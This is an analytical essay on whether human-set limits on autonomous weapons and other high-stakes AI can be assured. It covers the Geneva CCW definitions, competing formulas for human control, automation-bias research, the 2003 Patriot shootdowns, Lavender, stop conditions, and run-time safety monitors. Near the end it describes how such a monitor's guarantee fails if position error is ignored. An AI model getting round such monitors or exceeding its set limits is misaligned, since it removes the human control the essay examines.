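# Autonomous AI in military and other high-stakes decisions: can human-imposed limits be assured?

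## Autonomous systems and the limits people set on them

An autonomous system is a machine that, once a person has switched it on, does a task without further instructions by responding to what its sensors or data feeds pick up. Armed forces have used such machines for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Hospitals, power stations, stock exchanges and airlines also use autonomous systems.

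People seldom let autonomous systems act without limits, which are conditions on what a system may do, where, for how long, or with whose approval. Some limits are stop conditions, meaning that a breach must end the system's action, either through the system's own mechanism or on a person's order. Armed forces are giving machines more of the work of detecting, advising and attacking, and they promise that people will continue to set the limits. The value of that promise depends on assurance, which is justified confidence that a limit will hold in use, based on evidence that others can examine.

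### What the machine does and what the person does

A machine that advises gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and has no physical effect of its own. The software of Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, marks objects in video and satellite imagery for human analysts. A hospital heart monitor that sounds an alarm at a dangerous rhythm has the same role.

Other machines prepare an action but cannot carry it out until a person approves, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In its semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence battery tracks an incoming missile and calculates the interception, but an operator must authorise the launch. Most defibrillators in railway stations work the same way. The device analyses the patient's heart rhythm and charges itself, but a bystander must press a button to deliver the shock.

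The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, during an engagement, the Phalanx gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. An implanted defibrillator also acts without input, since its patient may already be unconscious. Someone may be watching such a machine and be able to intervene (a human on the loop), but the machine can act without their approval.

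The operator's role often depends on a setting. Patriot also has an automatic mode, which its crew can select. The role can also shift without anyone changing the setting. Sari notes that some advisory tools leave the operator an open decision, while others may reduce it to confirming the software's output.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Almost every modern weapon performs some function autonomously. Conn (2025) lists navigation, obstacle avoidance, target identification and decision support among the functions that can run autonomously, so a definition that counted any of them would cover a large share of existing arsenals. Most definitions focus on selecting and engaging targets, the functions that raise the legal and ethical problems. The US Department of Defense's directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention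 by an operator. Campaigners use nearly the same test. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) addresses systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing and without human input.

Governments have worked out their own description of autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a group of experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The June 2026 draft, which Sari reproduces, covers any weapon that, together with the technology integrated with it, can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator taking part in those steps. The group adopted its final report, which includes a characterization of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to remarks by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting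 Parties* transcript. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 states party to the treaty agreed.

Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the words. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to go by its design purpose or primary function. The talks call these weapons "lethal", but under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of that December, a system used only to wreck objects or cause injury still counts as one. That clause addresses an objection, reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, that lethality is an effect and autonomous weapons can have others.

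Several things commonly called killer robots are not autonomous weapons. As the Turkish outlet Anews points out, a remotely piloted drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to a human operator. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, however sophisticated its autopilot. Neither is a program that only recommends targets. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts, but a human decides whether to strike. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates is also excluded, because it doesn't select a target. According to Sari, a mine doesn't select one either, because it reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing candidates. A separate CCW protocol already governs mines.

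The boundary is difficult to draw for groups of targets. On the chair's recorded reading, a weapon falls outside if the people planning the attack have themselves determined the group, such as a particular formation. It falls inside if they have named only a class of objects and the weapon determines which members to attack. Some delegations wanted a tighter line. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Bangladesh asks for the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each one. Ireland saw a loophole in the exclusion itself, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the more ground it covers. The chair's statement settles the case of a class but does not address Ireland's point. That point seems a good one, since a weapon sent after a known convoy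 may arrive forty minutes later and meet a different convoy.

"Select" also suggests more choosing than these weapons do. In NATO doctrine, planners take a prospective target through the commander's guidance, intelligence development, quality control, legal validation and a prioritized list, and then somebody must positively identify it just before the attack. Sari argues that no weapon in service performs that whole sequence. The usual counter-example is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a United Nations panel linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that the panel's account, even if accurate, doesn't establish that the munition itself developed and validated the targets. Autonomous weapons mostly take over the final steps of searching for a match and striking it, after people have fixed the target category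 and most of the limits.

### Fixed automation and learned models

Autonomy and artificial intelligence are separate properties, though people often confuse them. Phalanx operated autonomously decades before the current kind of AI existed. Maven uses deep learning but only makes recommendations.

In fixed automation, engineers write out each condition and the system's response to it. A much simplified rule for a ship's gun might be to fire if an object is within a certain range and closing on the ship above a certain speed. An examiner can read that rule and work out what the gun will do for any combination of speed and range. Large fixed programs still contain mistakes, and their rules can interact in ways nobody foresaw, but examiners can inspect the rules.

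A learned model gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. To build one that recognises radars, developers collect many recorded signals and label each as a radar or as something else. They feed the recordings to a program with a very large number of adjustable values. At first its output is close to random. A training procedure measures how far each output is from the correct label, shifts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the outputs are mostly right. The finished model gives each new signal a score. In a hypothetical case where the developers set the threshold for a radar at 0.90, the weapon would treat a signal that scored 0.93 as a radar.

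None of those values is a definition of a radar. If a signal is unlike anything in the training recordings, the developers generally can't work out the model's output by inspecting the model; they have to run it. This is a large part of why AI in targeting may make a weapon harder to predict or explain, as Anews reports, citing the UN. The large language models that companies now connect to software tools are also learned models, trained mainly on text, and have the same problem.

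Some learned models also keep changing after release. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A model whose values stay fixed during a mission meets that condition but can still misread a signal.

One machine can contain both kinds of software. A weapon can use a few lines of ordinary code to keep time and check the boundary of its search area, and a learned model to recognise targets. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the system as a whole will respect its limits, because the answer may differ from one limit to the next.

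### When a decision is high-stakes

Limits on autonomous systems matter most when a mistake would quickly cause grave harm that is hard to reverse. A bank's program that wrongly refuses a mortgage may do serious harm, but the applicant has time to complain and the bank can change its decision. A missile fired at the wrong aircraft kills people within seconds or minutes. Control of nuclear weapons is the extreme case.

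Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 9 kilometres out. The crew has 30 seconds to respond. Having so little time is a decent argument for letting the gun act alone, but it also means a crew member would struggle to catch the gun's mistake. People tend to be least able to take back a decision in the settings where they most want to hand it over, so they have to rely more on limits set in advance.

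### Four questions about one munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a commander launches one with three limits: it may attack only radars, only inside a marked area, and only for one hour. Israel's Harpy works in a similar way. After launch into a predefined area, it searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation.

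On the Geneva reading, the invented munition is an autonomous weapon because the commander specifies a class of targets and the machine finds a target in that class. It would be one even if every radar in the area were unattended and nobody could be hurt. A missile fired at one radar that the commander had already located would not be an autonomous weapon, although its seeker might work in much the same way. Sari observes that such a missile begins to fall into the Harpy's category if the operator widens the release settings so that it may attack any radar in a search area. This is a little hard to reconcile with a test of what a system is capable of, since the hardware may be the same on both missions.

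Assuring the commander's three limits depends on whether people can state each limit, enforce it in the machine, show that it holds, and bind those in charge to keep it.

The one-hour limit is easy to state once someone decides whether it runs from launch or from arrival, and the area can be given as coordinates. "Only radars" is much harder. The commander presumably means enemy military radars, not those of an airport or a weather service, and not one on the roof of an occupied block of flats. The munition can measure only whether an emission resembles an entry in its library. The difference between what the commander means and what the munition measures is partly a legal matter. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to refrain if the expected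 civilian harm would be excessive.

Lawyers disagree about when that verification must happen. The International Committee of the Red Cross, on Sari's reading, suggests that the operator must finish it before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty applies to the actual object under attack, which nobody has identified at launch. If the Red Cross is right, the commander must set limits so tight that any radar they allow the munition to attack would be a lawful target. Sari's view would leave part of the checking until the munition is in flight, and somebody would have to decide how much of it a machine can do.

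Each limit depends on a mechanism to enforce it. A timer can disarm the munition after sixty minutes, and the December 2025 draft calls for similar safeguards, either timely deactivation or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. But a boundary is only as reliable as the munition's estimate of its own position, which may be wrong if an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The rule about radars depends on the accuracy of the matching. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if the hour runs out during the final dive.

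Showing that the limits hold takes evidence from outside the design office. The manufacturer can fly the munition on a test range against radars it owns, but the enemy's radars may transmit differently, and the enemy has every reason to make them do so. Governments have agreed on little about what such evidence should contain. The final Geneva report dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), a disappointed campaigner's account. In den Bosch, who presented the same report, stressed that its risk measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. Both descriptions can be true, because the text could require a state to understand its munition without naming the properties that an outsider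 would ask to see.

A person sets the one-hour search limit and can change it. The limit is about as clear as a limit can be, a timer can enforce it, and a few successful test flights would be good evidence that the timer works. But the commander can still enter ten hours on the next mission, and the ministry can still order a version without the timer. IHL already binds both of them, but it does not specify how long a munition may search. In November 2026 the CCW's members gave their experts two more years of talks and left open whether any instrument on these weapons will be legally binding.

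## Human control and when it is only nominal

Governments and armed forces often promise that a person will stay in control of a weapon. Some of the phrases they use for this would apply even to an operator who approves everything that appears on the screen.

### Four formulas

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe only whether a machine waits for a person's approval. An inspector can tell which arrangement a weapon has by checking whether it fires when nobody touches the controls. Neither term covers what the person knows or how long they have to think.

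Article 36, a British campaign organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that most people would reject a machine that applies force with no human control, and that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't in control either. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity", because diplomats could use it without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. But the ambiguity also meant that nobody had to specify what "meaningful" required.

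*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for the outcome. The radar-hunting munition described earlier fails tracking even if a person approved its launch, because it doesn't take into account whether a radar sits on an occupied block of flats, which its commander would want to spare. A system that nobody supervises could in principle meet both conditions. The account explains well why pressing a button is not control, but it is hard to turn into a test, because nobody can list in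 advance every reason that might matter.

The United States prefers the wording of its Department of Defense directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander's decision about when, where and why to use a weapon can therefore be enough, without anyone approving each target. Varella (2026), writing for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the American delegation proposed in March 2026 to replace "human control" in the Geneva draft with "good faith human judgement and care". In September, responding to a related suggestion, Pakistan's delegate said that care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act, so a diligent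 commander could meet a duty of care whatever the weapon could do.

The fourth formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from the Geneva talks. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, lists Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the Red Cross among its supporters at a consultation in May 2025, although Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". Britain described judgement as the decision about where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and limiting its effects. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. The United States argued that IHL contains no such requirement and that states read the words differently, so a detailed list of measures would be clearer. Australia agreed that human control is not a separate legal duty, but accepted the phrase as a compromise because control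 is a way of complying with the law.

Supporters of the phrase did not mean that somebody must steer the weapon throughout. At the September 2026 session, Norway welcomed the chair's draft for making clear that the phrase "does not necessarily mean constant direct human control", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey stated much the same reading shortly before the group adopted its report, according to another United Nations transcript. The Red Cross also accepted that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

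States disagreed about whether a human decision before launch is enough. Israel objected to language that might require a human determination for each use, arguing that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and preset limits. Norway replied that a decision before activation will sometimes be enough but not always, because the duty of constant care requires a fresh assessment when circumstances change. It backed an Irish proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement while the system operates. Singapore called that impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. As Norway read it, the Irish wording requires less than Singapore feared, because a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon only when the law requires that judgement. That reading is reasonable, but it does not settle what to do when the law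 requires a judgement and nobody has time to make one.

The order of the words also mattered. The chair's late revision referred to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older order suggested continuous supervision. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine controls itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. In den Bosch used the new order when he presented the adopted report, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. At the same meeting, Russia repeated that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves.

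Three invented situations show how much the formulas differ. No official body has ruled on such cases, so the entries are interpretations, except those in the two rows about the loop.

| Formula | An operator approves each target after a two-second glance | A ship's gun fires by itself while its crew watches | A munition searches for an hour and nobody can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
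| Human on the loop | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Meaningful human control | Forbids | Permits only if the crew understand the gun and can stop it in time | Forbids, if control must come at the time of attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Permits, if a commander exercised judgement earlier | Permits | Permits, if a commander exercised judgement before launch |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Doubtful | Permits | Permits within limits on targets, area and time |

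A two-second glance satisfies "human in the loop", the loop term that sounds strictest. It clearly fails only "meaningful human control", a formula the United States has resisted for years. Nigeria raised this problem in September, when it asked that control "directly or indirectly" not permit nominal or ineffective human involvement.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

A person controls a machine's decision only if they could have changed it for a good reason. To do so, they need information about the target and its surroundings, some of it from a source other than the machine. A reviewer who sees only the program's conclusion can only agree with it or guess whether it is wrong.

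Human operators also need time. Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it, Varella reports. The Interagency Institute, another participant, argued that control is meaningful only while operations move no faster than people can think.

Understanding a system means, above all, knowing how it fails. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, considers adequate understanding of a weapon's effects a key component of meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) similarly treats testing in realistic and varied conditions, and adequate predictability and reliability, as essential to meaningful human control.

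Finally, the person needs authority to refuse. Their refusal must stop the attack, and they must be able to refuse without expecting punishment for slowing the work. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed at length the capacity to intervene. But whether a junior officer with a quota would dare to use it depends on the command, so testing the weapon can't settle that question.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

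On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them, and the human in the loop approved the launch.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The crew's training had covered mostly generic threats and little about recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew did have authority to hold fire, and the board thought that if they had waited, the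 computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the officer's order triggered the launch, though the officer had not decided to fire.

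The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the Patriot's software, and that this protocol suited a heavy missile attack. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so more than four alarms in five would have been false. A crew who understood this would have had good reason to doubt the screen, but their training encouraged them to trust it.

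### Lavender

Critics describe Lavender as a program that, like Habsora, only recommends targets, in this case people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli military had used the program to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after a manual check of several hundred names found the program right about 90 per cent of the time.

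The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

If the officers are right, their review lacked both time and independent information. Twenty seconds per name is 180 names an hour, and checking someone's sex reveals almost nothing about whether he is a combatant, since the 10 per cent who were wrongly marked would mostly have been men too. If the military is right, a real examination took place, but the military's published reply does not include how long an examination typically took or what share of names analysts rejected. Both accounts could be partly true, since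 a directive may require a check that officers under pressure don't carry out. Logs of review times and rejections would largely settle the matter, but outsiders have not seen any.

### How often people catch a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest military-themed experiment on it, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If that pattern holds among soldiers, a short introductory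 course on AI could make operators more prone to it. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and switching to a machine's answer is not always a mistake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested how people respond to a robot's advice about whether to kill. In two experiments, 135 and 423 participants saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to launch a simulated drone strike. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

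Professionals do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated about 46 per cent correctly when it was wrong. Training in AI does not fully protect against the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who received sound advice throughout. The studies of doctors do not reproduce the conditions of a targeting cell, but they suggest that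 expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a targeting program sends a reviewer 100 recommendations an hour and that 10 of them are wrong. The reviewer has 36 seconds for each and catches one error in five, about as often as the inexperienced radiologists gave a correct rating when shown a wrong suggestion. The reviewer therefore rejects two of the wrong recommendations and approves the other eight. If the reviewer rejects no correct ones, 98 targets go forward and about 8 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review.

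Improving the program may make the reviewer worse at catching its errors. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Rare errors are hard to notice because the reviewer gets used to finding nothing. In the invented example, the developers might cut the errors from ten an hour to one while the reviewer's catch rate fell from one in five to one in twenty. Far fewer wrong targets would pass, but almost entirely because the program had improved.

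### What human review adds

Even the poor reviewer in the example stops two wrong attacks an hour. A reviewer may also notice a repeated error, such as a program marking aid workers because of how they use their phones, and get someone to suspend the whole list.

Whether a person improves an AI's decisions depends on the knowledge or skill they add. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. This supports giving reviewers information that the program lacks, since a reviewer with the same data and less time has little to add. People can also overlook correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner,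 killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending towards them. The ship's own system correctly showed it climbing.

Another argument for human approval is that it makes somebody responsible. But Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence. A nominal reviewer is useful to an institution because they can take the blame, which is a reason to be suspicious when officials cite human approval without giving any figures for it.

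Researchers have found several ways to help people catch more of an AI's errors, though most take time. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" on 199 people, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. It reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked it less. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy. In a separate experiment by her group, two-person crews missed as much as people working alone. Adding a second signature may therefore do very little unless the second person works independently.

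Airport scanners insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they find. A military reviewer could be tested with planted errors in the same way, provided that the system removed every planted target before anyone could attack it. The command would then have a catch rate that an outside examiner could check. The December 2025 draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems asks only for measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but sets no required catch rate.

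Reducing the number of decisions probably helps most. In the invented example, suppose the command cuts the flow to 20 recommendations an hour, of which two are wrong, and the extra time and independent information let the reviewer catch four out of five errors. Two wrong targets then pass review every five hours, down from forty. The command also attacks far fewer targets, which is why commanders in a hurry resist the change.

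Such measures do not help the air-defence crew in Singapore's example, who have to use their judgement when they set which objects the gun may fire at, in which direction it may fire, and how long it may stay in automatic mode.

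## Stop conditions in weapons

Sailors who switch a ship's gun to automatic make their decisions before a missile appears, and those decisions limit the gun only if something stops it from going beyond what they allowed. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Sauer, 2016) describes guns like Phalanx as firing at inanimate targets, from fixed mounts, within tightly set parameters and time frames. A munition that searches a district for an hour will meet far more situations that nobody planned for, so its stop conditions matter more.

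### What can end an attack

A stop condition needs a trigger and a response. The trigger can be a clock, a position, a failed match, a count or a person's command. The response can be mild, as when a munition breaks off its dive and resumes searching, or final, as when it blows itself up. Designers can combine triggers and responses fairly freely, so a timer may send a drone home, disarm its warhead or detonate it.

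| Limit or ending | What enforces it | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A timer that disarms the weapon | A clock and a power supply | The clock starts at the wrong event |
| Area | A comparison of the weapon's position with stored coordinates | Satellite or inertial navigation | Jamming or false signals corrupt the position |
| Target type | A classifier, or a match with a stored library | Sensors, and examples that resemble the battlefield | A civilian object looks like a target |
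| Number of engagements | A counter that locks the trigger | Memory and, for a group of weapons, a link between them | Weapons that have lost contact each keep their own count |
| Commanded halt | A receiver that breaks off the attack | A person, enough time and a radio link | The command arrives late or not at all |
| Self-destruction | A charge that destroys the weapon | A working fuse and detonator | The charge fails, or fragments hit people below |
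| Self-deactivation | An essential part that runs out, such as a battery | The rate at which the part runs down | The weapon goes dead but its explosive stays on the ground |

Duration is the easiest limit to enforce, because the weapon carries its own clock and an enemy has no simple way to interfere with it. Clocks can still be inaccurate. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second and stored the value of one tenth with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After running continuously for 100 hours, it had counted 3.6 million tenths and its time was off by about a third of a second, so the radar was searching more than half a kilometre from the missile. An error of that size would make no practical difference to a one-hour search limit.

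A weapon's positioning system is much easier to attack than its clock. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that Russian jamming had cut the success rate of the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell to less than 10 per cent within months. An area limit that relies on the same satellite signals would also be less reliable wherever those signals were jammed.

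A limit on target type is harder still, because the weapon must recognise something rather than measure it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition described earlier, has a fairly simple test for target type and also aborts its dive if the radar stops emitting. The enemy's radar crew can therefore stop the attack by switching the radar off, although a silent radar may be all the attacker wanted. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb relies more on learned recognition. Before the strike, its software learns what a type of target looks like, and it then compares this with what the bomb's camera picks up. The user's settings determine whether the bomb may go on to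 a secondary target.

There is little experience with target-type limits in difficult surroundings. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. For other settings, he considers a broader stop condition, under which the weapon disengages whenever an attack would require a legal judgement it cannot make. He regards this as the least technically demanding way to comply with the law after launch, but restrictive, since the weapon would have to disengage even if it endangered only civilian property. It may be more demanding than he suggests, because the weapon would still have to detect parked cars and occupied houses, which is again a recognition problem. The condition might also prevent it from ever attacking in a town.

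A cap on engagements limits the harm even if the classifier is wrong every time. The cap is trivial to enforce in a munition that destroys itself on its first attack, but enforcing it across a group takes some planning. Suppose a commander launches ten munitions and allows three strikes in total. If the munitions share a count by radio and the enemy cuts the link, each munition's count may still show strikes remaining after all three have been used. It is safer to arm only three munitions before launch and use the other seven just to search for targets.

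### The measures in the Geneva text

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, which the group revised before adopting its final report, covers most of these limits. Its firmest clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Under the draft, states should also restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

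At the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledged that the measures set no precise limit on area or time, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It still wanted every measure to be compulsory, with the details varying from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances. Bangladesh objected that expressions such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

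The ICRC took the word "can" in the chair's text to mean that users must be able to do the things listed, but need not always do them. On that reading, a munition with an adjustable timer would satisfy the measure on duration even if its commander set the timer to the maximum. The measure would guarantee a means of limiting the weapon, but the commander would still have to use it to set a stop condition.

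The chair's text for that session also omitted the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Some delegations evidently thought "scale" already covered it, but the ICRC replied that an explicit reference gave useful, concrete guidance. The ICRC has the better case, because a commander can limit a weapon to one square kilometre and one hour and still let it strike forty times.

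In August the ICRC (2026) had also recommended that any binding instrument restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" and ban those that target people. A tank meets that definition, but a school is a military objective only while soldiers use it, and may stop being one an hour after they leave. The restriction would suit what machines can check, since a sensor can recognise the shape of a tank but is unlikely to detect that a platoon has moved out.

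The draft puts "and/or" between timely deactivation and self-destruction or its milder forms, so states can choose either or both. A munition with no radio receiver could therefore comply by using a timer, and a munition with a receiver could comply without a timer. A timer ends a mission that has gone on too long, but only a command can stop a particular attack that someone has just recognised as a mistake. The draft does not define "timely".

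The draft's rule against significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention protects all these limits from the weapon's own software. Engineers can enforce it by storing the limits where the targeting software can read but not change them. It is harder to decide how big a change must be before the rule applies. On 3 September the chair told delegates that his revised text used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to another United Nations transcript. Lawyers may be more familiar with "material", but an engineer still can't tell from it whether a 500-metre detour needs a person's approval.

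Turkey put its own reading of the clause on record the next day. According to a United Nations transcript, it said the clause does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is unobjectionable for navigation, since a munition that flies around a hill still has the same mission. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean attacking whatever launched it. On Turkey's reading, if a commander authorises self-protection in general terms, a munition sent to attack radars might lawfully attack a truck that launched a missile at it.

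Human Rights Watch reported that the final version removed references to design and development. This is a loss for stop conditions, because a commander can shorten a weapon's search on the day of the attack but cannot install a self-destruct charge. The adopted text does refer to legal reviews, in which a ministry could reject a weapon that lacks such a charge.

### A small monitor over a complex controller

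Run-time assurance is a way to enforce a limit on software that nobody can fully examine. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the basic arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. A much simpler monitor checks, many times a second, whether a plain backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. If the next step might make that impossible, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the backup takes over.

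The monitor therefore has to act before the machine reaches the boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition flies at 50 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area and needs 250 metres to turn. The monitor checks the munition's position every half second. The munition covers 25 metres between checks, and the measured position may be wrong by another 25 metres, so the monitor must order the turn at least 300 metres inside the edge. The monitor needs no information about why the complex controller was flying that way.

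Suppose the enemy jams the satellite signals and the munition falls back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the craft's own movements and becomes less accurate over time. After ten minutes the possible error has grown to 2,000 metres, so the margin becomes 2,275 metres. If the permitted area is a square four kilometres across, even its centre is only 2,000 metres from the edge, so a properly built monitor would already have ended the mission. Under jamming, the limit on area therefore also limits how long the mission can last. A manufacturer can get longer missions by ignoring the growing error, but then nobody has any assurance that the munition stayed inside the area.

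The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When little margin remains and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Civilian operators also rely on automatic stops, in places such as reactors and stock exchanges.

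In the radar-hunting munition, the monitor would sit between the targeting software and the circuit that arms the warhead. It would pass on an order to arm only if the hour had not run out, the position was inside the area by a sufficient margin, and no halt command had arrived. The monitor's program is small enough for an examiner to read and check case by case, and the findings would hold even if the learned model changed completely. Whether testing can prove that the finished device works is a separate, statistical problem.

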